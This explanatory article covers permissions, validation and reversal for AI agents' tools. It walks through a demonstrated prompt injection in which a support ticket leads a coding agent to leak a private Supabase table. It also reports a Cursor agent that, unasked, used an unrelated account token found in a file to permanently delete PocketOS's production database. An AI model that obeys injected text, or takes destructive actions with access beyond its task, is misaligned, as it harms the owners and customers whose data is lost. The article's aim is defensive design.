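# Governed tools and APIs for AI agents: permissions, limits, validation and reversal

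## What a tool is and what a governed tool layer adds

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. An AI agent is a language model that other software, called the host, runs in a loop with access to tools. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as "look up order" or "issue refund". The host runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next output.

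*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. OWASP (2026), an open-source security community that ranks the main risks in software built on language models, now ranks "excessive agency" third, up from sixth according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The term covers agents that can do damage because someone gave them more functions, permissions or independence than the job required.

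An organisation that wants an agent to do real work can give it raw credentials, such as a database password or the master key to a cloud account, or it can build a governed API. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that one program offers to others. A governed API offers a fixed set of operations and checks identity, inputs and policy on every call. The case for using one depends on how a tool call works.

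### One call from start to finish

A customer writes to an online shop's AI agent that her parcel never came and she would like her money back. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, lists refunds for lost orders among its examples of what a tool might do. A refund tool is a useful case because it is ordinary, moves money and is awkward to undo.

The host sends the model a list of tools along with the customer's message. Each entry has a name (say, `issue_refund`), a plain-language description of what the function does and when to use it, and an input schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the arguments the function accepts and their types. The refund tool's arguments might be an order number and an amount.

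If a refund looks like the right next step, the model outputs a structured request containing the function's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a common text format for data. The request alone doesn't move any money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. The host reads the request, runs the function in ordinary code and gets a result, such as a confirmation or "no such order". It adds that result to the conversation and runs the model again. The new output may be a reply to the customer or another tool request, which repeats the loop. The model receives the function's schema and result, but never its code.

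A governed tool layer acts between the model's request and the host's execution of it, while the refund is still only a line of text that software can inspect. The enforcement point is the software outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each tool call. Surapani and colleagues describe it as the boundary between the agent and whatever system the call would reach. They also argue that the moment of the call is the right unit for security analysis, since that is when someone's identity, intent and permission must all match one particular action.

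The organisation that deploys an agent cannot always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. Usually the operation has finished by the time the developer's application sees the response, so only Anthropic could have checked it beforehand. But according to Anthropic, most tool traffic goes to functions that developers define and run themselves, and a refund function would be one of those.

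### Why the check has to sit outside the model

A simpler option is to write the rule into the model's instructions, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". This will work most of the time. But Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a rule learned in training holds only with some probability, which shifts with the context. The same is true of a rule in the model's instructions. They imagine a checker that correctly refuses bad requests 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that. A line of code that compares the refund with the order total gives the same answer every time.

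The attacker doesn't need to be the person typing, either. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that an agent reads, so that the model follows them as though they came from its user. This works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable mark to tell them apart. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, give the example of a travel agent that searches for flights to Paris. A compromised search tool adds an instruction to its results to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker. In the shop, an attacker could put a similar instruction in a customer's complaint or a courier's delivery comment.

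The host may not be able to simply strip out instructions that arrive in data because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents often need to act on what they read. Tool documentation, for example, is outside text that changes what an agent does, and an agent summarising one bug report may properly go on to read a second report that the first depends on. An attack differs from these cases in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, and current systems have trouble establishing where text came from. It therefore seems safer to assume that some injections will succeed and to restrict what a fooled agent can reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP ranking, takes the same view.

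Attackers manage this less often than the attention might suggest. Prompt injection tops the 2026 ranking despite what Infosecurity Magazine calls limited incidents. But the case for an outside check doesn't depend on attackers. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition of the ranking, defines the weakness regardless of why the model went wrong, so a model that invents an order number is reason enough for the check.

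### Three ways to change a customer's record

Suppose a customer asks the agent to change the email address on her account. The shop could make this possible in at least three ways.

The shop could give the agent a database password and a tool that runs any statement in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The agent could then update a customer's address in seconds by writing a statement that changes one row. But the same password works for a statement that omits the customer's number and overwrites every address in the table. The database checks whether the login may update the table, but it has no information about which customer is in the conversation. Any precautions the shop's website takes before changing an address, such as sending a confirmation message to the old address, are in the website's code, which the agent bypasses. The case involving Supabase, a hosted database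 platform, centres on this kind of direct access.

Giving an agent database access through a tool doesn't by itself restrict that access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open protocol by which servers describe tools to AI applications and run them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a sample definition of a function named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a free-text query. The function has a name, a description and a valid schema, but what it can do depends almost entirely on the database login it uses. An administrator can narrow that login's permissions, as OWASP recommends. For example, an agent that suggests purchases may need only to read the products table. But ordinary table permissions are poorly suited to expressing rules such as "the old address must confirm first".

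The second way is a general-purpose API token. A token is a secret string that proves to an API that the caller has certain permissions. With the common kind, anyone who has the string can use those permissions, including someone who finds a copy in a file. A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, such as "read orders" but not "delete customers". Some services offer narrow scopes, while others offer only one that covers the whole account.

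This is an improvement on the password, because the API has a fixed list of operations and probably rejects a malformed address. But a token the shop created for its back office may well also permit deleting the customer or exporting the entire customer list. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which establishes whether this caller may take this action now. An agent with a valid token can pass the first check and still not be authorised to make the request. A broad token of this kind was involved in the deletion at PocketOS, a customer of the hosting company Railway.

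The third way is a narrow function, `change_my_email`, that takes one argument, the new address. The host's code fills in the customer's identity from her signed-in session. The function checks that the address is valid and that the account is not frozen, waits for confirmation from the old address, and then writes a single field. It still needs a database credential, but the credential stays in code that the model never sees.

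Leaving the customer's number out of the arguments prevents an injected instruction from using that argument to direct the function at somebody else's account. OpenAI recommends the practice mainly for reliability, on the principle that a model should not have to fill in what the application already has. In its example, a `submit_refund` function takes no arguments and code supplies the order number. OpenAI's "strict mode", which makes the model's arguments conform to the schema, is a weaker protection. It does not ensure that the values make sense, so the model can still request a refund of 4,000 when it should request 40.

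These security ideas are decades old. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, and the later literature on agents often returns to two of them. Least privilege means that every program and user works with only the access the task needs. They saw its main benefit as limiting the damage from accidents and errors, which account for most of what goes wrong with agents. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because authority can change. For an agent, this means the fortieth call in a session gets the same check as the first.

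They also described the narrow function, which they called a "protected subsystem". This is a bundle of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data, and everyone else must use specified entry points. The owner can then impose any rule that can be programmed. Their examples include allowing access only on weekdays between nine and four, and allowing a file to change only if two users agree. The second example, from half a century ago, is an approval gate, a point at which a call waits until an authorised person accepts or refuses it.

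Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because it assumes somebody knows what the task is. A phone app has a more or less fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. A user gives an agent its task in a sentence and may change it in the next. Christodorescu and colleagues use the case of a user who asks an agent to comment on a particular bug report and then asks it to summarise the same report. Only the first request needs write access, and only to one comment box. They also note that a check is limited by the information available to it. When an agent drives a browser by clicks and keystrokes, the enforcement point has very little to judge, whereas a call to `issue_refund` includes an order and an amount that a rule can refer to.

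Narrow functions help with both problems, but someone has to build and maintain each one, and the agent cannot handle cases that nobody foresaw. A shop that hands over its database password instead has a more capable agent on the first day, which is probably part of why people do it.

### The eight parts of a tool specification

The definition that a model receives is a thin document. OpenAI's version has five fields: a type, a name, a description, the parameters and the strict-mode setting. There is no field for who may call the function or for how to undo what it did. A developer can write such things into the description, but then they are only more text for the model to follow or not. A tool specification is the fuller written statement, meant for the people who build, approve and audit the tool, and for whoever configures the enforcement point. It has eight parts, each of which answers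 a question:

- Purpose: what is this tool for, and what must nobody use it for?
- Identity: on whose authority does the call run, and how does the API verify that?
- Inputs: which arguments does the tool accept, who supplies them, and what values are valid?
- Limits: how much may one call do, and how much may all calls do together over a set period?
- Approvals: which calls wait for a person, and for which person?
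- Logging: what record remains of each call, including the refused ones?
- Errors: what does the caller learn when a call fails, and is it safe to try again?
- Reversal: how can someone undo or offset the effect, and for how long?

The parts of a governed tool layer do different jobs, so a strong one doesn't make up for a missing one. OWASP, for example, lists logging and rate limits as measures that contain damage but don't prevent it, while minimal permissions and human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens.

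The refund tool makes all eight questions hard to answer. The customer, the support team and the shop each have some claim to be the authority behind the call. Twenty modest refunds may be worse than one large one. The payment company's system might accept a refund but fail to confirm it, so the host cannot determine whether a second attempt would pay the customer twice. Once the money is in the customer's bank account, the shop has to ask her to return it.

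## Direct database access: the Supabase case

Supabase's MCP server lets a coding assistant run SQL on databases that Supabase hosts. In 2025, General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated an attack through this server. A developer working in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. Members of the public write these tickets, and text in one of them can lead the agent to read a private table and copy its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

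In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this a "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. He notes that most such attacks need a user who has connected several MCP servers. Here a single server provided all three, because the agent could read the private tables, read the tickets and write new ticket messages.

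No one has reported a real attacker doing this to a Supabase customer. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), its reply of 16 September, states that the company knew of no customer who had lost data through MCP.

### Why row-level security did not help

Supabase databases have row-level security, a control that seems well suited to this problem. It is a set of rules on which rows of a table a user may see. An administrator attaches a condition to the tickets table, such as "the customer number on the row matches the current user", and the database adds that condition to every query, no matter who wrote it. A customer who requests all tickets then gets only her own.

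Whether row rules apply, though, depends on which login runs the query. They don't apply to Supabase's `service_role`, which is meant for back-end code that has to work across all customers, such as a nightly billing job. The agent in the demonstration used that role, so the attacker's request reached the database as ordinary SQL from a login with the right to read everything.

Supabase disputes the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security. It says that the database still enforces the rules and that this particular server ran with higher privileges. Both descriptions fit the same facts. The difference matters mostly for choosing a fix, since changing the login might have helped but rewriting the row rules would not have.

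It is less clear how much row-level security would have helped. A developer who maintains an app can often read every table in it, so if the agent had logged in as the developer with row-level security on, the same query would still have gone through. The rules control what each login may see. In this attack, a stranger's words led the agent to write the query, and the database has no record of that.

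### Supabase's reply and its current advice

In the September reply, the writer admits that his first reaction was to argue about the set-up. He then accepted that many people who build apps by prompting an AI have no separate test database or security team and develop directly on production data, the real data of a running app. The company had already tried wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions inside them. It tested that warning on weaker models, which injections fool more easily, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. The reply therefore recommends that developers never connect an agent to production data and instead use a development database or anonymised copies.

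Supabase now repeats that advice in its documentation and adds that developers should not give the server to their customers, because it works with the developer's permissions. For people who must connect to real data anyway, Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which runs every query as a read-only user of Postgres, the database software Supabase uses. It also recommends limiting the server to one project, switching off unneeded groups of tools, and keeping manual approval on for each tool call. However, the September reply warns that users get tired of approving calls and that a malicious instruction can be off screen.

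These settings do quite a lot. According to Supabase's notes for developers, read-only mode also disables the tools that deploy code, pause a project or merge a development copy into the main database. But the developer has to ask for them. The company's dashboard adds the settings to the server address automatically, while the bare address gives an agent write access to every project in the organisation. (Write access brings a risk of destruction as well as disclosure, though the deletion at PocketOS went through an infrastructure token and not through SQL.)

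As Willison notes in Supabase's favour, read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration as General Analysis ran it, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. Supabase still calls prompt injection its main concern in read-only mode, which seems right, because an agent that has read a secret may have another tool that can send it out. Researchers have also found ways to bypass the read-only modes of some database connectors. Supabase's mode relies on a restricted database login, which should be harder to bypass than a filter that tries to spot dangerous queries from their text.

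Supabase has delivered some of what it promised in September. It now hosts an MCP server, which it had never done at that point. It also planned tokens with finer permissions, but developers who register their own login application for the server must still grant that application write access to every available scope.

### "List my open tickets", written two ways

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* discusses a chat agent that looks up customers' orders. The agent has permission to read the whole orders table, but no customer may see another's orders. The same applies to support tickets.

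Suppose customer 4127 has signed in to a shop's website and asks its agent for her open tickets. If the agent has a tool for free SQL, the model might write this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = 4127 AND status = 'open';
```

The query is probably correct, but only a number written by the model keeps other people's tickets out of the answer. The model might copy the wrong number from earlier in the conversation, or use another customer's number because the user claims to be that customer. The shop can instruct the model always to filter by customer, but Google Cloud warns that such instructions typically don't protect the data. A smaller problem is that the asterisk requests every column, including any private notes staff have written about the customer.

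The alternative, on the same lines as `change_my_email`, is a function named `list_my_open_tickets` whose input schema is empty. When the model requests it, the server runs a query that a developer wrote beforehand:

```sql
SELECT id, subject, opened_at FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = :session_customer
  AND status IN ('open', 'waiting_for_customer')
ORDER BY opened_at DESC LIMIT 20;
```

The server takes the value of `:session_customer` from the signed-in session and binds it, sending it separately from the statement. The database then treats the value as data, even if it contains SQL. Binding does not check that the customer number belongs to the signed-in customer. If the model supplied the number, the server could bind it correctly and still return the wrong person's tickets.

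The query also contains a business rule. In this shop, a ticket awaiting the customer's reply still counts as open. The column's name doesn't show this, so a developer had to learn the rule once and write it down. The function returns three columns and at most twenty rows, so the staff notes never reach the model. If the shop later splits its tickets table in two, a developer rewrites the query, and the tool keeps its name and meaning. A model that writes its own SQL would need the new layout, and a query based on the old one might fail or, worse, run and return half the tickets.

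These benefits depend on how the function is designed. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) describes two sets of tools for the same sample film-rental database. One has thin functions that mirror the tables, which a developer might ship first. The other has five functions built around jobs, such as summarising a customer's account. These accept names and titles and contain all the joins and business rules. A thin `get_ticket` that accepts any ticket number would leave much of the original problem in place.

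Narrow functions would have blocked the attack in the Supabase demonstration, because a support agent that can only read tickets and reply to them has no function that reaches the private table. An injected instruction could still make the agent send a foolish reply. If the agent can read every customer's tickets, it could also copy one customer's complaint into another's ticket, so the shop would have to limit each session to the ticket being handled.

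### How much written-down meaning is worth

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026), a vendor study, tried to measure what happens when a model must guess the business rules. Three models answered 100 questions about a retail dataset. When given only the list of tables and columns, they answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly. When also given a four-kilobyte document explaining the measures and conventions, they reached 67.7% to 68.7%. The choice of model made almost no difference.

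The researchers work for Cube, which sells software for storing this kind of definition, so the result needs independent confirmation. It also doesn't show that functions beat SQL, because the models wrote SQL both times. Still, a person is unlikely to catch the errors it concerns, because the query runs but returns a wrong number. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also cite a test by dbt Labs, another vendor of such software. When models used its predefined measures, their failures were mostly refusals to answer, whereas their failures in free SQL were wrong figures given with confidence.

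### The case for open-ended queries

Suppose an analyst wants to know why refunds rose in March, and whether the rise came from customers whose parcels went through a new courier. No developer has written a function for that question. A fixed function for monthly refund totals would help only at the start, and she may not know what else she needs until she has seen the first few results. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent for this kind of work, which writes a query, examines the result with a short program, then revises and reruns the query until it can answer the question.

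Free SQL needn't mean an unrestricted login, either. Databases had tools for restricting people long before agents arrived:

- A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table. It can leave out columns or combine tables in an approved way.
- Masking replaces sensitive values, such as all but the last digits of a card number.
- A read-only role can run queries but cannot change data.
- Row rules limit each login to certain rows.
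- An isolated copy lets an agent make mistakes away from the live system.

Google Cloud recommends giving each agent its own account and using these database controls as a second barrier in case someone steals the agent's token. How narrowly an administrator can restrict access depends on the product. According to Google's list, BigQuery can protect single columns and Spanner can set read and write permissions by table and column, while Firestore's controls apply to a whole database.

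This weakens the argument for functions more than their advocates tend to admit. If the query ran under customer 4127's identity, row rules would limit any SQL the model wrote to her own tickets. The important step in the ticket example was taking her identity from the session, and a shop can do that in either design. Functions are still better for changes that take several steps, like the confirmed change of email address. They also stop an agent from running a heavy query that slows the database for everybody.

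In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) tested whether models follow database access rules given in the prompt. They took three public collections of questions about databases and invented plausible job roles for each database, with a policy that listed which columns each role could use and for what. The model had to write a correct query within the policy, or refuse if the question required forbidden data.

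GPT-5 broke the policy on 2.6% of requests in the easiest collection and 17.8% in the hardest. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 4.9% and 13.3%. A small model specialised for SQL reached 82%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The counts include cases where a model should have refused but answered from permitted columns, which would mislead the user without leaking anything. For GPT-5-mini in the middle collection, only about a third of the violations involved forbidden columns.

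Hiding those columns from the model had mixed results. Violations fell for several models, but for GPT-5-mini they more than doubled, from 12.7% to 26.8%. It more often guessed the names of hidden columns and answered questions it should have refused. Fei and Yang conclude that the database itself should keep enforcing permissions. They add that a blocked query still leaves the user without an answer, and that silent masking is hard to diagnose. For example, an agent might total the rows it can see and present the result as the total for the company.

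Column permissions also fail to prevent some disclosures. In Fei and Yang's example, a role may not see salaries but may see hourly wages and hours worked, which can be multiplied to get the salary. A function can prevent this by never returning both figures for the same person, but only if its designer anticipates the problem.

BridgeScope, a toolkit that Weng, Liu and colleagues built at Alibaba, takes a middle approach. It splits SQL access into separate tools for viewing the database's structure, reading data, changing data and managing transactions. An administrator can give an agent the reading tool and withhold the ones that change data, although the agent still composes its own queries.

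### What the comparisons measured

On accuracy, experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour letting the model write its own queries. They compare rather different things, however.

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 openly available models on questions about 114 data files. Each model tried the questions once by writing Python and once with a fixed set of 100 tools. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 98.8% of easy questions correctly with code and 97.3% with tools. On hard questions, it scored 94.0% with code and 69.6% with tools.

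Much of that gap probably comes from the size of the tools. Each did one small operation, such as filtering rows or taking a mean, and a hard question needed about 16 calls on average. If each call succeeded 98% of the time and no error could be repaired, all 16 would succeed about 72% of the time. The test also favoured code, as K and colleagues acknowledge, because they kept only questions that models had already solved in code. It also used Python on files, whereas a Supabase agent would use SQL on a database. The result is fair evidence against building an analyst's toolkit from very small tools, but we can't infer much from it about `list_my_open_tickets`, which needs only one call.

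*Live API-Bench* (2025) comes closer to the question because it used real databases and SQL. Most models completed more tasks by writing SQL than by calling functions, except in the REST-BIRD collection. Functions may have done better there because one call can answer more or less a whole question. For example, one function takes the name of a county and returns the ratio of free school meals there. *RAG Strategies for Natural Language-Based SQL Query and REST API Call Generation* (2026) tested models that had to work from documentation and found calls to web APIs comparatively difficult. The model had to pick the right operation and construct its parameters correctly.

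Functions built around whole questions soon become numerous, and a long list can make it harder for models to choose the right one. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites evaluations in which models chose the right tool less often as the list grew, with losses of up to 85%. Companies seem to have noticed this problem. GitHub's ordinary API has more than 600 operations and its MCP server has 51 tools, while Slack went from over 200 methods to 8. But K and colleagues found that their larger models did at least as well with all 100 tools as with only the ones a question required, while the small models did worse, so long lists may be becoming less of a problem.

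None of this makes SQL written by agents reliable. In *Sophrosyne*, Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan (2026) gave agents the kind of access that Supabase and most other database companies offer, where the agent lists the tables and then inspects those that look useful. On 157 hard questions, GPT-5.4 answered 30.6% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 41.4%, even with the exact background notes for each question. The agents tended to inspect irrelevant tables and then use them in their queries. Newer systems appear to do better. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which includes tests with Claude Opus 5.5, reports high accuracy for agents with tools, even on databases that appeared after the models' training, though it used different questions.

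Researchers have paid less attention to safety. No study seems to have compared free SQL with narrow functions using the same agent, database and attacks. The safety case for functions therefore rests on how they work and on demonstrations like the one by General Analysis. That is quite strong support in the ticket example, but nobody can yet say how many leaks a company would avoid by switching.

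### Which tasks suit which design

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can list the questions in advance, whose data the agent can reach and whether it changes anything.

| Task | Access that suits it |
|---|---|
| A customer views or changes her own records | Narrow functions, with her identity from the session |
| Support staff handle tickets | Functions tied to the ticket in hand, with no route to unrelated tables |
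| An analyst explores a new question | Free SQL through a read-only login, on a copy or on views with masked columns |
| A team needs the same figure every week | A function or view, once someone has checked the query |
| A developer builds or tests an app | Free SQL, including changes, on a development database with invented data |

The hardest case is a developer investigating a bug that appears only in live data, because made-up data won't reproduce it and no existing function covers it. The General Analysis demonstration was close to this, since the developer had a fair reason to look at real tickets. A read-only login that excludes the tables of secrets would help, and so would removing the agent's other ways of sending data out during that session. The developer could also read the tickets herself instead of using the agent.

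## A broad token and an instant delete: PocketOS and Railway

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. The Supabase demonstration depended on free-form SQL, but this agent used an API that had named operations and a published schema and checked every caller's token.

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway on a volume, a disk that Railway attaches to a running service. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when he didn't yet know whether he would get the data back. After recovering the data, Railway replied with Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each side had a reputation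 to protect, but both published the same request and agree on most of what led to it.

### The deletion and the recovery

On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up where developers test changes. When a login credential didn't match the one the system expected, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

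The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a request with one operation, `volumeDelete`, and the ID of the volume that held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

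Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this should not have been possible. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

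On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### Where the accounts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. That matches Crane's first post but not the later recovery. The 30-hour figure also seems to be a misreading, since Crane was counting how long he had waited for a firm answer from Railway. His customers were already working again by then, with large gaps in their records. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Cooper helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in, which may be true but doesn't cover most of the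 weekend.

The dispute over backups is harder to settle. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab says that a cascading delete, which removes an item and whatever depends on it, made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies of every customer's data in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

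Crane is right on the practical point, because a customer can't plan around a copy that only the hosting company can find. Railway warns in *Backups* that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In a guide to Postgres, it adds that backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and recommends exporting a separate copy to guard against deletion.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab accepts that the API lacked an undo and that Railway made it too easy to create a broad token. Skye Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, puts more of the blame on PocketOS for using the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane says the agent was working in staging. Both accounts can be true, because the job was in staging but a file the agent could access contained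 a token for production. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

PocketOS seems to bear some of the blame. Crane says that nothing on the token-creation page warned him how much the token could do. But months earlier, Railway had told customers in its *Public API Reference* that a token tied to their account could access all their resources and that they should not share it with anyone.

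### One operation with two behaviours

When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway used a soft delete, which hid the data at once but kept it recoverable for 48 hours. But a program that called `volumeDelete` deleted the volume immediately, with no undo.

Railway had documented the difference, at least in part. Its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the operation would permanently delete the volume and its data. The difference had also affected another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

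According to Abdelwahab, the API worked this way because automated release scripts relied on it. When a script presented a valid token and called an operation, Railway's server ran it, and it handled the agent's request the same way. Because the token carried Crane's authority, the server could not distinguish the agent from him.

The API did much of what a governed API should do. It offered a fixed set of operations, checked the token and received a valid ID. But it had no policy on deleting a volume that a business was using. Railway had already written a sensible policy for this, but applied it only to deletions made through the dashboard. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation rules out this kind of gap because it requires a check on every access to an object, however the request is made.

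The agent's request also gave only a volume ID, without naming an environment. Railway distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said, among other things, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The API could still have guarded against such an error by requiring the caller to name the environment and refusing the call if the volume was in use in another one. A narrow `delete_staging_volume` function would give stronger protection, because the environment would be fixed in code that the model can't change.

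### Railway's four levels of access

Railway offers three kinds of token in its dashboard. It also supports OAuth, a standard way for a user to let an application act on their account without giving it their password.

| Type of access | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | One workspace, usually a team's |
| Project token | One environment in one project |
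| OAuth | The permissions that the user grants, for the workspaces or projects they select |

The PocketOS token was an account token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power, and that Railway offered no way to restrict one by environment. He was wrong about the restriction, because Railway had offered project tokens, which are limited by environment, since at least August 2025.

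Crane seems to have been right that a customer could not restrict a token to certain operations. Railway's *Public API* lists no such setting for the tokens a customer creates in the dashboard. This weakens Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed". Crane needed a token that could only manage web domains, and a company's public domains normally belong to its production environment. A project token for production might have let him manage them, but as far as the documentation shows, it could also have deleted the production volume.

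Narrow tokens are also less convenient. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a Railway customer, jjao, couldn't get a workspace token to work, then learned that account tokens were different and that the task required one. People in that position will probably create the broadest token next time, because it works.

### What Railway changed

Railway announced in its *Changelog #0288*, dated 1 May, that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as they did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab says the company also delayed the deletion of backups, so they no longer disappear with the volume.

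He also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share, and no token has to be stored in a file. Access tokens that Railway issues through OAuth expire after an hour, which makes a forgotten one much less dangerous. Crane says Railway was already promoting the server on 23 April, the day before the deletion.

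Consent doesn't guarantee narrow access, though. An application can request a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens after the first expires. The sign-in for Railway's command-line tool asks for administrator access to workspaces and projects. The protection offered by the MCP server's fixed set of tools depends on which tools are in the set, so Abdelwahab overstates it when he claims that the fixed set means an agent can't "go rogue" through the server. `volumeDelete` also belonged to a fixed set of operations.

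The soft delete has limits too. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after accidentally replacing a volume on 7 May. According to the reply on Railway's forum, the owner of a deleted volume has 48 hours to restore it through an emailed link, but nobody can recover a wiped volume. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, but if a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday, the 48 hours will already have passed.

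Customers have since run into side effects. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. Railway would have to keep any such option away from agents, or the original problem would return. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, kept repeating a deletion that had already worked, because the API returned `true` while the volume stayed on the list. An agent could easily do the same. A response such as "queued for deletion, recoverable for 48 hours" would be clearer.

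Organisations should also test restoring deleted data before they need to recover production data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a user attached a soft-deleted volume of development data to a service and still couldn't get the data back.

### Which controls would have worked

Some of these controls would have prevented the deletion, while others would have made it a shorter and cheaper outage.

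| Control | Would it have stopped the call? | Would it have limited the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | No, the agent already had them | No |
| Project token for staging | Yes, though it could not manage production domains | Not needed |
| Project token for production | Probably not | Only by protecting other projects |
| Token for domain changes only | Yes | Not needed |
| Access that expires after an hour | Very likely, unless a refresh token was stored with it | No, if the token was still valid |
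| Approval by phone or email | Yes, if the person refused | No, if the person approved |
| 48-hour soft delete | No | Yes, though the service stays down until someone restores the volume |
| Recent backup held elsewhere | No | Yes, apart from data added since the backup |

The controls that stop the call cover only this token and this route. An agent that fails with one token might search for another, and some jobs require permission to delete volumes. Soft delete helps in those cases because it works even if nobody predicted the mistake. With it, PocketOS would probably have had an outage of minutes or hours instead of losing a weekend.

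The written rules failed even though they were fairly explicit. One told the agent never to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the model had to extend the rule to cover it. It did so only after the deletion, when Crane questioned it and it listed the rule among those it had broken.

Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production. Crane doesn't explain why they failed here. They may have failed because the agent used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, and the destructive part was one word inside the request. A filter on the developer's machine would need information about what that word does in Railway's API. Railway's server already had that information, along with the token and the volume's ID, so it was a much better place for the check.

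Crane reaches a similar conclusion and asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, wouldn't achieve that, because an agent can type a name. Approval by text message or email is better, provided the agent can't read the messages. Whether a call justifies that interruption depends largely on how hard it is to reverse.

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but a credential available in staging could also reach production. The remedy is to keep any credential that reaches production off the machine where a staging agent runs. Confining an agent to staging can be awkward, because staging is often a poor copy of the real system. In the podcast interview *Railway* (Latent Space, 2026), Cooper argues that staging always drifts from production, and proposes temporary copies instead. The platform would copy the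 services an agent needed and alter any personal data. The agent would then make and test its changes on the copy before anything reached the live system. This would help with bugs that invented data doesn't reproduce, but the agent's credential would have to work only on the copy.

### The July 2026 database wipe

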